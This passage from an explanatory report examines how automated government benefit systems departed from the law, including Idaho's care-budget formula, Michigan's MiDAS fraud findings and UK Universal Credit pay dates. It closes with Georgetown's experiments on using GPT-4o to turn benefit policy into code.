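A second secret was harder to dismiss because it involved a publisher's copyrighted booklet, which assessors used to score people's abilities and behaviour. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but not copy them, and the state would not allow the booklet at hearings. The publisher said that copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers. Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed this harm. Participants needed only the relevant pages, and a court order could stop them from sharing those pages.

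### What the data looked like

To build the formula, Idaho started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one person's budget appeared as $24 million. In the end the software could use 733 records, or 21% of the original set. (Winmill's decision says that 66% went unused, which seems to leave out the first 1,300.)

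The state argued that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. That could be true if the missing records were a random selection, but one region was substantially under-represented, apparently because a change in its record-keeping had left data incomplete.

By the state's estimates, the tool gave inadequate budgets to as many as 10% or 15% of participants, which would be 360 to 540 people. The state replied that the average participant spent less than their budget, but that does not help someone whose budget is too small. The state had planned to recalculate it every year but had not done so. A manager said lawyers had advised against testing or improving the tool during the lawsuit.

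Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, which violated due process. He also found the appeals process inadequate. To get a larger budget, people had to show they needed it for their "health and safety", but the state had never defined the phrase and did not explain its refusals. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and one service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the letter. Winmill ordered the state to plan regular tests of the tool, define the standard and make sure each person had someone competent to help with an appeal.

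The state won one point. Winmill rejected the argument that limiting these budgets was discriminatory in itself, since every state benefit has financial limits.

### Idaho since the settlement

In a broader settlement later in 2016, Idaho agreed to develop a new system with advice from participants and their families. It planned to introduce a new budget model in June 2022, but that spring the plaintiffs' lawyers raised concerns about it, according to a memo published by the Idaho Legislature (2026). A court order then blocked the new tool, as News From The States reported. The state also tried to keep the manual for a newer assessment secret, but the court twice refused to allow this.

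In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to speed up the work. The ACLU of Idaho said on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page in late 2025 that the state still had no fair new system. Ten years after the settlement, people in the programme therefore appear to be getting their budgets under the arrangements the lawsuit left in place.

### Do formulas treat like cases alike?

Two nurses might give the same person different hours of care, whereas a formula gives the same hours to everyone with the same answers. Arkansas officials said the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a spokesperson called the new one "much more objective", according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The early days of Dutch student grants showed that this worry is reasonable, but people who lost hours pointed out that there was little evidence of such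 bias among Arkansas's nurses.

A formula's results are also only as consistent as the answers entered into it. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. A nurse with discretion could have ignored such a misleading answer when setting the hours. De Liban said that people whose condition had not changed got wildly different scores at different assessments. Fries replied that studies suggest this rarely happens.

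The formula could also treat similar people very differently, since one point on one question could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. People with the same condition could get different results in different states, because New York's version left out diabetes problems that other versions counted. An October interview in STAT (2025) describes a study that also found wide variation in five states' algorithms for deciding who is eligible for home care.

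Even perfect consistency would not show that 32 hours was enough for Dobbs. Arkansas could have doubled or halved the hours for every group without making the formula any less consistent.

Fries defended the formula as a research-based way to divide limited money, and said its complexity was no more of a problem than a washing machine's. But Dobbs could not check her result the way anyone can check whether a washing machine has cleaned the clothes. Fries also said that Arkansas had ignored advice to phase in the cuts, and recommended giving staff some discretion to adjust the results.

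That would give up a little consistency for a chance to catch errors. Idaho once had a similar arrangement in which staff could reconsider the budget that the software produced, but the state abolished it. Staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with low budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review, so the share of all budgets that were wrong may have been much smaller, but staff were clearly finding people who needed more money.

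## Michigan's unemployment system: fraud found without evidence of intent

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software found that tens of thousands of people had committed fraud. Until August 2015, it could issue a fraud finding, add a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit, and start taking tax refunds and wages, all without an official examining the case.

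### The legal test and the coded rule

Fraud requires intent, so an overpayment alone is not fraud. The person must have knowingly given false information or concealed something to get benefits they were not due. Michigan law also required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts.

MiDAS applied business rules that the agency called logic trees. Judge David Lawson described these rules in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a case against the companies and officials behind the system.

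| | Legal test | Coded rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as fraud | Knowingly misstating or hiding information to get benefits | A mismatch in the records, followed by no reply or certain answers to a questionnaire |
| Who decides | A person who examines the facts | The software, or staff using the same logic trees |
| Someone who made an honest mistake | May have to repay, but owes no fraud penalty | Owes the penalty if they miss the deadline or pick the wrong answer |

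MiDAS could not assess intent. Some multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the person also said they had not meant to give false information.

A mismatch in wage records might suggest that someone received too much money, but it doesn't show whether they lied, misread a form or had an employer who reported the wrong dates. A failure to reply adds little to that evidence, and nothing if the person never saw the questions. An agency can't observe intent or wait forever for a reply, so it has some reason to draw conclusions from silence, but the evidence it already has must still support the accusation.

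The agency had adopted this rule before FAST Enterprises, the company that built MiDAS, joined the project in 2011, according to the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had repeatedly advised against the logic trees for fraud.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

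MiDAS compared the wages employers had paid with what claimants had reported, and sent a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. Claimants had ten days to answer if they had chosen to correspond online, or fourteen if they used paper.

The agency also used MiDAS to review claims from the previous six years, some dating from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. People who had long since found work had little reason to open an old benefits account. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose benefits ended in June 2013, received her questionnaire in her online account in May 2014. She said the email alert gave no sign that it was important.

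The questionnaire was also worse than the form it replaced because it no longer gave facts about the allegation or warned people that not answering would lead to a finding of fraud.

If the deadline passed, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud, usually at night. It then sent two notices with the same title and form number. In one, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid the person. In the other, it accused them of intentionally misleading it but gave no reason for thinking the error was intentional. In a separate list, the agency demanded the money back plus a penalty of twice the overpayment for sums under $500 and four times for $500 or more. Cahoo's penalty was $28,380 on benefits of $7,095.

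People had 30 days to appeal. The notices did not tell them that they could appeal later if they had good cause, which Tennessee's Medicaid letters also left out. After 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment, then intercepted their state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

Kristen Mendyk had moved by the time the agency wrote to her. MiDAS completed three fraud findings against her within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and the state later collected $5,983.71 from her refunds and wages. She eventually conceded that she had reported the wrong wages, but said it was a mistake. MiDAS could not assess whether an error was intentional.

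Involving staff did not necessarily help, because they followed the same logic trees. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside almost every step. The post office returned a notice in November 2014, and Davison gave the agency a new address in December. The agency sent its next fraud finding to that address in January but never sent the questionnaire again. She won a late appeal in 2017.

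### Income spreading

Some of the mismatches were not real. When the agency had only an employer's quarterly figures, it could divide the three months' wages equally among the weeks. This method, called income spreading, was a version of Robodebt's averaging.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks and then loses the job. For the other eight weeks of the quarter, the worker receives $300 a week in benefits and correctly reports no wages. For simplicity, assume that anyone who earns $500 in a week gets no benefit.

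| | Legal test | Income spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in each week on benefit | $0 | $6,500 ÷ 13 = $500 |
| Overpayment for eight weeks | $0 | $2,400 |
| Fraud penalty | $0 | $9,600 |
| Total demand | $0 | $12,000 |

Robodebt would have added a 10% penalty to a false debt, whereas Michigan's penalty was 400%. If the worker did not answer the questionnaire, MiDAS would also have treated the invented wages as deliberately hidden.

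Khadija Cole's notice stated that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, which is consistent with dividing a quarterly total of about $9,535 by 13. The agency demanded $362 for each of those weeks, or $4,706 in total, plus a penalty of $18,824.

The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had recommended income spreading for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The US Department of Labor later disallowed using it to establish that someone had worked in a particular week.

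### Why Michigan automated

MiDAS cost $47 million and was part of a larger project to modernise the agency. Officials wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, detect more fraud and recover more money, according to the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw. The tender asked for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to Lawson's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

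CSG helped write the tender and told the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too punitive. Fraud costs employers and the state money, and some staff may have been too lenient. But their reluctance was also a safeguard, because it gave them a reason to ask whether a claimant had meant to deceive.

CSG suggested that MiDAS propose a decision for an examiner to review. But an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so accepting the proposed decision would have been easier.

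### What the 93% figure covers

In its first recheck, in 2016, the state reviewed about 22,000 cases in which MiDAS had found fraud by itself, and 93% of those findings were wrong. That figure is the best-known statistic about MiDAS, but it covers only part of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged, according to Michigan Public (2016). Sander Levin, a member of Congress who had requested the inquiry, called on the state to recheck the rest.

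The agency said it had left those cases out because staff had worked on them and contacted the claimant (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). It agreed to review them in January 2017 and published interim results that May (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Michigan Public (2017) reported the final figures for cases decided by computer, and SBAM, a small business association, reported those for cases that went to an investigator.

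| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: computer alone | about 22,000 | 93% |
| May 2017: some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| August 2017: both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

The 70% is the best overall figure, although it excludes 4,955 cases that people had already appealed. It is not clear why the number of computer decisions nearly doubled between the first and final reviews. If the 40,195 include the original 22,000, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest.

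Some claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have reported something incorrectly. The May review gives reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had spread wages over a quarter. It reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. In another 15%, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. In 5%, there had been no overpayment. The reversal rates therefore show how often the agency could not support its accusation, which is a fair measure of error when the accuser has the burden of proof.

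Staff involvement gave limited protection against wrong fraud findings. Staff had taken part in every case in the May review, yet almost half of the findings did not hold up, mostly because of income spreading.

In 2019, a federal appeals court attributed the 93% figure to Michigan's Auditor General, relying on the plaintiffs' complaint. The plaintiffs' lawyer later conceded that the figure came from news articles, and that the state had never produced the Auditor General's report the plaintiffs had described. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the Auditor General did criticise MiDAS, partly for not telling people clearly why they were accused of fraud.

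The state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That averages about $470 for each of the 43,928 reversals, but many people had not yet paid anything.

### The end of automatic findings

Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. She testified that staff had told her MiDAS was labeling matters such as late filing as fraud. In September the Department of Labor warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make these decisions. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. The department formally found a violation that November.

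People accused of fraud had meanwhile sued in federal court, in *Zynda v. Arwood*, and the parties settled in early 2017. The settlement made binding the practices that the agency had adopted since August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The settlement also required the agency to suspend collection under the automated system and review the old findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

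### Bauserman and the state's liability

Refunds did not compensate people for what they went through while the state held their money. Grant Bauserman had collected benefits for about six months when the agency accused him of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while his case was unresolved. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it afterwards returned his money.

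The agency first argued that the lawsuit came too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit started when the state took someone's property, not when it issued the fraud finding. Otherwise people could have run out of time before they knew the agency had accused them.

The agency then argued that people could not claim damages from the state for a breach of Michigan's constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that they could, unless the constitution left enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy existed. The court found the ordinary benefit appeal inadequate because the plaintiffs were challenging how the state had taken their property, not just whether they qualified for benefits. Two of the dissenting judges argued that only the legislature could create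 a right to such damages.

The court had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether MiDAS had violated their rights. The case could have covered up to 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022). The state settled for $20 million that autumn, Bridge Michigan reported, which would be $500 each if split equally among 40,000 people.

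### Cahoo: contractors and officials

Cahoo and four others sued officials and contractors in federal court in 2017. Their case raised the question of whether a company can be liable for coding an unlawful rule that a government gave it. The same question applies to Colorado's and Tennessee's systems.

FAST and CSG said the agency alone had controlled the logic trees. FAST added that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, and that no law at the time prohibited automatic decisions. Both companies denied that they were "state actors", which they had to be for anyone to sue them for violating constitutional rights.

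Lawson rejected these arguments. Both companies had worked closely with the agency, under its supervision and using state email addresses, so the plaintiffs could sue them as state actors. CSG had recommended income spreading and helped write a tender for fully automatic decisions, so a jury could find that it should have foreseen the harm. FAST had configured nearly all of the system and promised in its contract that the software would comply with state and federal law. The good-faith defence failed because Michigan law already required a person to determine the facts, and federal law already required proper notice.

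The evidence against FAST was weaker. Witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had helped write the questionnaires, and Lawson accepted that FAST might have had minimal control over the agency's policies. But a contractor's promise to comply with the law means little if the contractor can excuse every breach by citing the customer's specification.

These rulings allowed the claims to go forward but did not find either company liable. The claims were still pending in June 2023, when the appeals court decided a separate question about Moffett-Massey and Geskey.

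American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In 2019 the same appeals court refused to dismiss the case on this ground, because the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. By 2023 the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them. The agency sent them questionnaires and notices, and took their money only months or years later. Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, held that no earlier case clearly prohibited this, and granted both officials immunity. One of the three judges dissented in part.

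Some of the evidence weakened the plaintiffs' case. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, and records showed 22 logins to her account between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. Still, the appeals court held only that the officials lacked clear warning that the notices were unfair, not that the notices were fair. Qualified immunity shielded the officials who had approved the system's forms from damages, but private companies cannot claim it, so the contractors who had built the system still faced possible damages.

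### What replaced MiDAS

The agency kept using MiDAS for eleven years after switching off its automatic fraud findings. State auditors later found that the agency had programmed the system incorrectly and that the system set fraud penalties too low in 49.4% of cases, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The state may have missed $840 million in penalties as a result. The agency had also removed some of the system's fraud controls during the pandemic.

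In late 2022, the agency chose Deloitte, which had built Tennessee's Medicaid system, for a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. The agency's director expected the work to take two years after the contract was finalised in 2023. The new platform, MiUI, fully launched on 9 November 2026. The agency closed its online, telephone and office services for a week to move people's records, and warned that some payments might be late (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*).

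*Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that MiUI is meant to automate routine work so that staff have more time for complex claims. Claimants now confirm their eligibility every week instead of every two weeks. The system has been in use for less than a month, so it is too early to judge its accuracy. Michigan still bans fraud findings based solely on discrepancies detected by a computer, but an official can also find fraud without evidence of intent by treating a claimant's silence as proof.

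## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The tables below compare the cases. The first sets each legal test beside the coded rule, and the second covers what happened.

| Case | Legal test | Coded rule | Who chose the coded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income in each fortnight | Yearly average | Human Services officials |
| Divided wages (Australia) | Income in the fortnight the person earned it | Payslip total spread evenly over its days | Unknown; staff did it from at least 1991 |
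| Automatic cancellations (Australia) | An official may cancel | The system always cancels | Nobody; the software kept the old rule |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Disputed; since 2019, benefit in proportion to costs paid | No benefit for the year after a small error | The benefits office, with the highest court's approval |
| Tennessee Medicaid | Consider every category | Miss categories whose indicator is absent | Nobody; the data did not load |
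| Medicaid renewals | Check each person | Check the whole household | Unknown |
| Arkansas home care | No set test; a nurse judged the need | Fixed hours for each of 23 groups | State officials |
| Idaho care budgets | No set amount, but not an arbitrary one | Formula built from 733 records | State officials |
| Michigan unemployment | Intent to deceive | A mismatch, then silence or certain answers | The agency |

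| Case | In use | People affected | Who exposed it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | About 433,000 | Recipients, lawyers, tribunal members | Government conceded in court |
| Divided wages | 1991 or earlier to 2020 | Up to 2.9 million | A senator and a tribunal | Reporting rules changed; Parliament later validated the debts |
| Automatic cancellations | 2022–2024 | 964 | Outside lawyers | Department stopped them |
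| Dutch childcare benefit | 2011 or earlier to 2019 | About 44,000 compensated | Parents, the Ombudsman, a few members of parliament | Highest court changed its reading |
| Tennessee Medicaid | 2019–2023 | Unknown | Enrollees and legal aid lawyers | State loaded the data; remedy still undecided |
| Medicaid renewals | Unknown start, to 2023 | Nearly 500,000 | Federal officials | States had to fix their systems |
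| Arkansas home care | 2016–2018 | About 4,000 lost hours | People who lost care, and Legal Aid | Court barred the formula; state replaced it |
| Idaho care budgets | From about 2011 | About 3,600 in the programme | Participants and the ACLU | Court ruled against it; replacement unfinished |
| Michigan unemployment | 2013–2015 | About 44,000 findings reversed | Accused people, staff, federal officials | Agency switched it off |

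The numbers of people affected are not directly comparable. Robodebt's figure covers people who faced an unlawful debt, while the 2.9 million includes everyone whose debt might be based on divided wages. Writers also sometimes apply a figure for one group to another. Gilman, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, applies Michigan's 93% error rate to all of the 40,000-plus accusations, not just the first batch that the state rechecked.

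### Five ways to change a rule

Several agencies replaced the information the law required with information that was easier to get. Robodebt used yearly earnings in place of fortnightly ones, Centrelink's staff used a payslip total in place of the days worked, and Michigan used quarterly wages in place of weekly ones. These totals could be accurate, so checking them against payroll records would not have revealed the problem.

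Other changes were omissions. Australia's employment software had no step at which an official could decide against cancelling a payment. Tennessee's software missed some disability categories, and the Dutch benefits office did not allow for a proportionate result.

The Medicaid renewal systems changed the unit of assessment from the person to the household. Robodebt similarly changed the assessment period from the fortnight required by law to a year.

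In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, officials also shifted the burden of proof onto claimants. If people did not reply or could not find old documents, officials treated the case against them as proven. TennCare shifted the burden at the appeal stage by making people identify a mistake before they could have a hearing.

Arkansas and Idaho used formulas to judge people's needs. Michigan and the Dutch tax authority used them to judge whether people had been dishonest. The Dutch authority, for example, treated a repayment of more than €3,000 as a sign of bad faith. A formula for dividing care is easier to defend, because the law may allow a state to ration care that way. The Arkansas court objected to how the state had adopted its formula, and the Idaho court objected to how badly the state had built its formula.

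Most of the cases combine several changes, and each change did more harm than it would have alone. Before Robodebt, an Australian officer who saw a mismatch with tax records had to investigate it, so a misleading income average mostly wasted the department's time. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the average, so a misleading one could leave them with a debt. Michigan went further by averaging wages, deciding intent by formula and treating a failure to respond as proof. The renewal systems made only one change, but it led to children losing coverage because a separate rule penalised families for not returning a form.

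### Who knew, and when

Some of Robodebt's officials had seen legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. According to the broadcaster SBS, Human Services consulted lawyers three times in 2015 without explicitly asking whether averaging was lawful, and Social Services did not pass on the advice it held. But in the Royal Commission's sealed chapter, quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Holmes found that Mark Withnell of Human Services knew of the legal problem when the proposal went to Cabinet. Holmes also found that officials deliberately withheld from the Ombudsman the instructions behind the 2014 advice. Officials claimed that the advice was about a different scheme, but the instructions would have shown that it was not.

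In Michigan, the head of the agency's policy group had advised against using the logic trees to find fraud. Dutch officials also received warnings, but mostly that the rule was harsh. They had better grounds than Robodebt's officials for thinking their rule was lawful, since the highest court had repeatedly said it was.

Nobody seems to have noticed the household fault in Medicaid renewals, the lack of discretion in Australia's cancellations or the two coding errors in Arkansas until long after the systems started running. The agencies that divided wages misunderstood the law.

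Even if an error starts as an honest mistake, officials who continue it after finding out are making a choice. The employment department kept cancelling payments for about ten months after its outside lawyers noticed the problem. Services Australia dealt with the Ombudsman for nearly two years without mentioning that its method of dividing wages might be unlawful.

The systems differed in who knew that the rules had changed. Even the officials in charge did not know about the renewal fault, the divided wages or the automatic cancellations. Under Robodebt and in Michigan, officials knew the rule, but the people it affected usually did not. Robodebt's averaging became public within months of the online launch, but the government kept claiming that nothing had changed. Coade (2023) reported that the Royal Commission called this a "constant misrepresentation".

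The cases differ in how open the changes were. The Dutch Council of State openly upheld the rule in its rulings. Arkansas gave public notice of its new regulation but did not explain what the formula would do. People in Idaho could see that their budgets had fallen, but the state hid the calculation. In Tennessee, TennCare misled people by assuring them in writing that it had considered them for different kinds of coverage.

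### How much was due to automation

Two of the rules did not depend on automation. Centrelink's staff averaged people's wages for decades, and Dutch judges repeatedly endorsed the all-or-nothing rule.

Robodebt turned an occasional manual practice into the default. Automation also removed the officer who might have noticed that a full-time student could not have earned A$600 a fortnight. But officers offer limited protection when they have to apply the same rule as the software, as Michigan's reviews showed.

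Software mattered most in Tennessee and in the Medicaid renewals. A caseworker could overlook a category or confuse a child's income limit with the mother's, but separate caseworkers would be very unlikely to make the same mistake for half a million people.

*Barry v. Lyon*, an American food stamp case, shows the role of automation more clearly. A new automated data match imposed a condition that federal law did not contain, and removing the match was enough to fix the problem. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, contrast this with Missouri, where a court found that the state had violated applicants' rights even though its software contained no wrong eligibility rule. The state required an interview, but its call centre was so congested that many people could not get through. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and nearly half of all denials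 were for procedural reasons. An agency can therefore turn away many eligible people even if its code matches the law.

### Universal Credit: a law written for the computer

In Britain, the minister made regulations that a computer could apply, and the software followed them. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people on low incomes, in or out of work. The software calculates it for monthly periods counted from the date the person first became entitled, using the payroll reports that employers send to the tax authority.

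Parents and people with limited capability for work can earn a set amount, the work allowance, before their benefit falls. At the time of the case, each pound they earned above that amount reduced their benefit by 63p.

Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, was paid on the last working day of the month. Because she claimed on 31 August 2017, each of her periods began on the last day of a month. If that day fell on a weekend, her employer paid her early, so two months' wages could be counted in one period and none in the next.

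Suppose a mother earns £800 a month, her full benefit is £950 and her work allowance is £292.

| | One salary in each period | Two salaries, then none |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit for the first period | £630 | £126 |
| Benefit for the second period | £630 | £950 |
| Total benefit | £1,260 | £1,076 |

She earns the same £1,600 either way but loses £184, which is 63% of the allowance she could not use in the second period. In 2018, when the allowance was £192, someone with Johnson's dates would have lost it four times. At 63% each time, the loss comes to about £484, close to the £500 a year Johnson described.

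The swings in payment also made it hard to budget. Claire Woods, who also sued, received £64.91 for a period with two salary payments and £1,281.19 for one with none. She wanted to become an occupational therapist, but the health service also paid staff on the last working day. She took a secretarial job at a livestock auction instead because it could pay her in the first week of the month.

In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal first had to decide what the regulations meant. They required the calculation "to be based on the actual amounts received" in the period. A lower court had thought that "based on" allowed a salary to be counted in the month it belonged to. Lady Justice Rose disagreed "with some reluctance". Many claimants receive bonuses, commission or lump sums, and under the lower court's reading officials might have to decide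 which period each payment belonged to. The regulations were meant to let a computer do the calculation, and Rose held that judges could take that purpose into account.

The claimants still won. The court held that the minister's refusal to add an exception for wages paid early because of a weekend or bank holiday was irrational. The department argued that simple rules always produce some hard cases and that changing the software would be expensive. One official put the minimum cost at about £7.35 million, and another thought a full rebuild would cost hundreds of millions. Correcting a case manually would take about an hour and a half.

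Rose replied that the dates were predictable years in advance and that the department had already fitted other exceptions into the system. In 2012, officials had told the minister that they were working on ways for the system to flag large changes in earnings. The Court of Appeal found no sign that anyone had told the minister about the pay-date problem.

Possibly 85,000 people were affected. At the lowest estimate, a permanent fix would have cost about £86 per person, less than half the single £184 loss in the example.

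This is a borderline case of software changing the law. The software matched the regulations as the court interpreted them, yet the outcome was still unlawful. The problem came from the design of the computer system, as Meers argues in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, but the legal fault was the minister's refusal to change the regulations.

A government can therefore avoid a mismatch between law and code by writing the law around the data it has. The US Congress did this with Medicaid's $580 income test, which probably helps more people than it hurts. *Johnson* limits this practice, but not strictly. Rose called the threshold for irrationality "very high", and Lord Justice Underhill stressed that the decision depended on the case's particular circumstances.

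### Why ordinary checks missed the errors

The Royal Commission found that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court did, and the Australian Government acknowledged this in its response. The right to appeal is one such check, but few people use it. In 2019, Colorado denied food stamps to 65,000 applicants, reduced or ended them for 39,000 recipients and began 7,516 overpayment claims. It held 262 hearings, or about one for every 425 of these decisions. Most of the decisions may have been correct, and agencies settle some appeals without a hearing, but a wrong rule could easily go unchallenged with so few hearings.

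People appealed more often in these cases, though still not often. Going by the Michigan figures, about 7% of those accused of fraud had appealed before the state's review. In Arkansas, there were 196 appeals against roughly 4,000 cuts, or about 5%.

Many people under Robodebt did not appeal because they did not know they had a debt. Others felt pressured to pay, and according to Community Legal Centres Australia, some borrowed money or drew on their pensions early to do so. But knowing about the right to appeal is not enough. *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* (2021) reports interviews with 28 people who had lost benefits for breaking work rules. Nearly all of them thought the decision was wrong and knew they could appeal.

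Lens writes in *Seeking Justice* that hearings are supposed to help ensure that officials apply the law consistently and as policymakers intended. Jerry Mashaw, who studied American disability insurance, argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, according to Daw and colleagues. He wanted agencies to monitor their own accuracy instead of waiting for complaints.

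Winning an appeal may not help anyone else, because the agency can correct one person's result and leave the code unchanged. Australian tribunals rejected averaging in individual cases, but the department kept using it. Even *Johnson* did not immediately protect everyone in the same position. Three days after the ruling, a minister announced in the House of Commons' *Universal Credit* (2020) debate that the government would not appeal. The Department for Work and Pensions still awarded one claimant £0 that August and again in November, each time after counting two salaries in one period. A first-level tribunal upheld these awards and two earlier ones on the grounds that *Johnson* could not help the claimant, according to the Upper Tribunal (2023), which set all four aside in *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*.

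Testing the software should be a more reliable check because it does not depend on claimants. *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on testing legal software, describes how staff at some agencies invent cases, work out the right answers from the law and compare them with the computer's. This works only if staff read the law correctly. Australia's employment department tested its software against its own business rules, which contained the error.

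The programmers in the bankruptcy experiment had a similar problem. Escher and colleagues found that every team tested its program, but in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in the testing. One programmer saw an error, tried slightly different inputs and, when the error did not recur, announced that the program worked.

The American food stamp program has a better check. Federal reviewers examine a random sample of case files for wrong decisions and payments. Error rates of this kind revealed a problem in Colorado. But the reviews focus on payment errors, so they provide little information about eligible people who give up before they finish applying.

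Outsiders can also test a system without seeing its code. Escher and Banovic put 68,983 invented households through Pennsylvania's online eligibility calculator, at an average of 11.5 seconds each. In one, the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The income limit for food stamps was $41,200 and the son's wages should not have counted, but the calculator showed the family as ineligible. When a researcher changed the son's wages to zero, it showed the family as eligible. It also showed a family with an income of $828,500 as eligible for free or cheaper school meals, although the limit was $55,815.

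Pennsylvania's policy manual was wrong too, because it still described a cash benefit that the state had abolished in August 2019. A programmer who followed it would have coded the abolished benefit. Users had little chance of finding such faults, because the calculator issued no official decision they could appeal and kept no record of what they entered. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024), which uses the same calculator as a case study, points out that the law often holds people responsible for errors made by software they relied on.

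Budgets gave agencies a reason not to examine closely whether their systems were legal, because following the law could mean losing savings the government had already counted on. Australian officials promised savings before they had settled whether averaging was legal, and the Dutch benefits office had to show that its fraud controls paid for themselves. In the Cabinet proposal for Robodebt, officials promised gross savings of A$1.1 billion. The government later refunded A$746 million, and the two class action settlements could cost it about A$660 million more.

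## Using language models to turn benefit law into code

In the cases so far, officials and contractors wrote the coded rules. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now draft such rules from a law or policy manual. The best current models do this well when the instructions are clear and someone can supply correct answers to test the code against. They are less reliable when working from a statute alone, and some of their mistakes are hard to spot.

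### Why agencies want it

In the United States, the rules for SNAP and Medicaid are scattered across long PDFs and websites. When a rule changes, a policy team, a technology team or a contractor has to update old software. One state practitioner called this "a scramble", according to *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, the Digital Government Hub's summary of Georgetown University research. Contractors are also expensive, as their charges for the Medicaid work requirement show.

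A language model could write the first draft of the code, and people could review it. Typically, someone gives the model the policy text. The model summarises the text, fills in a structured list of rules, such as the income limit for each household size, and turns the list into a program. People then test the program on cases where they already know the right result.

### Georgetown's experiments

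The full Georgetown report, by Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman, came out in March 2025. It covers four experiments on SNAP and Medicaid policy in seven states: California, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas for both programmes, Alaska for SNAP only, and Oklahoma for Medicaid only. All four experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the first also used the web versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

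| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about eligibility | Better when asked about one condition at a time than about all of them |
| Summarise official policy documents | Generally accurate, but often incomplete or partly irrelevant |
| Fill in a template of rules | Without the documents, 0% correct on income and asset limits but 100% on citizenship and work rules |
| Write a program | Partly correct at best |

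The scores in the third experiment differ so much because citizenship and work rules are similar enough across states that the model could have learned them in training, while income and asset limits vary more. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the relevant policy documents, it filled in the limits much more accurately.

In the fourth experiment, a simple request produced a program that ran but gave incorrect results. A detailed request, which corrected the first program's faults, did better. The researchers also produced a program in stages, from policy to summary to outline to code, but it did not run. Mistakes at one stage can carry over into the next, as happened with the law students' outlines in the bankruptcy experiment.

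The researchers concluded that models could help with the work but needed human supervision. That was a fair conclusion about GPT-4o, but the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### What newer models can do

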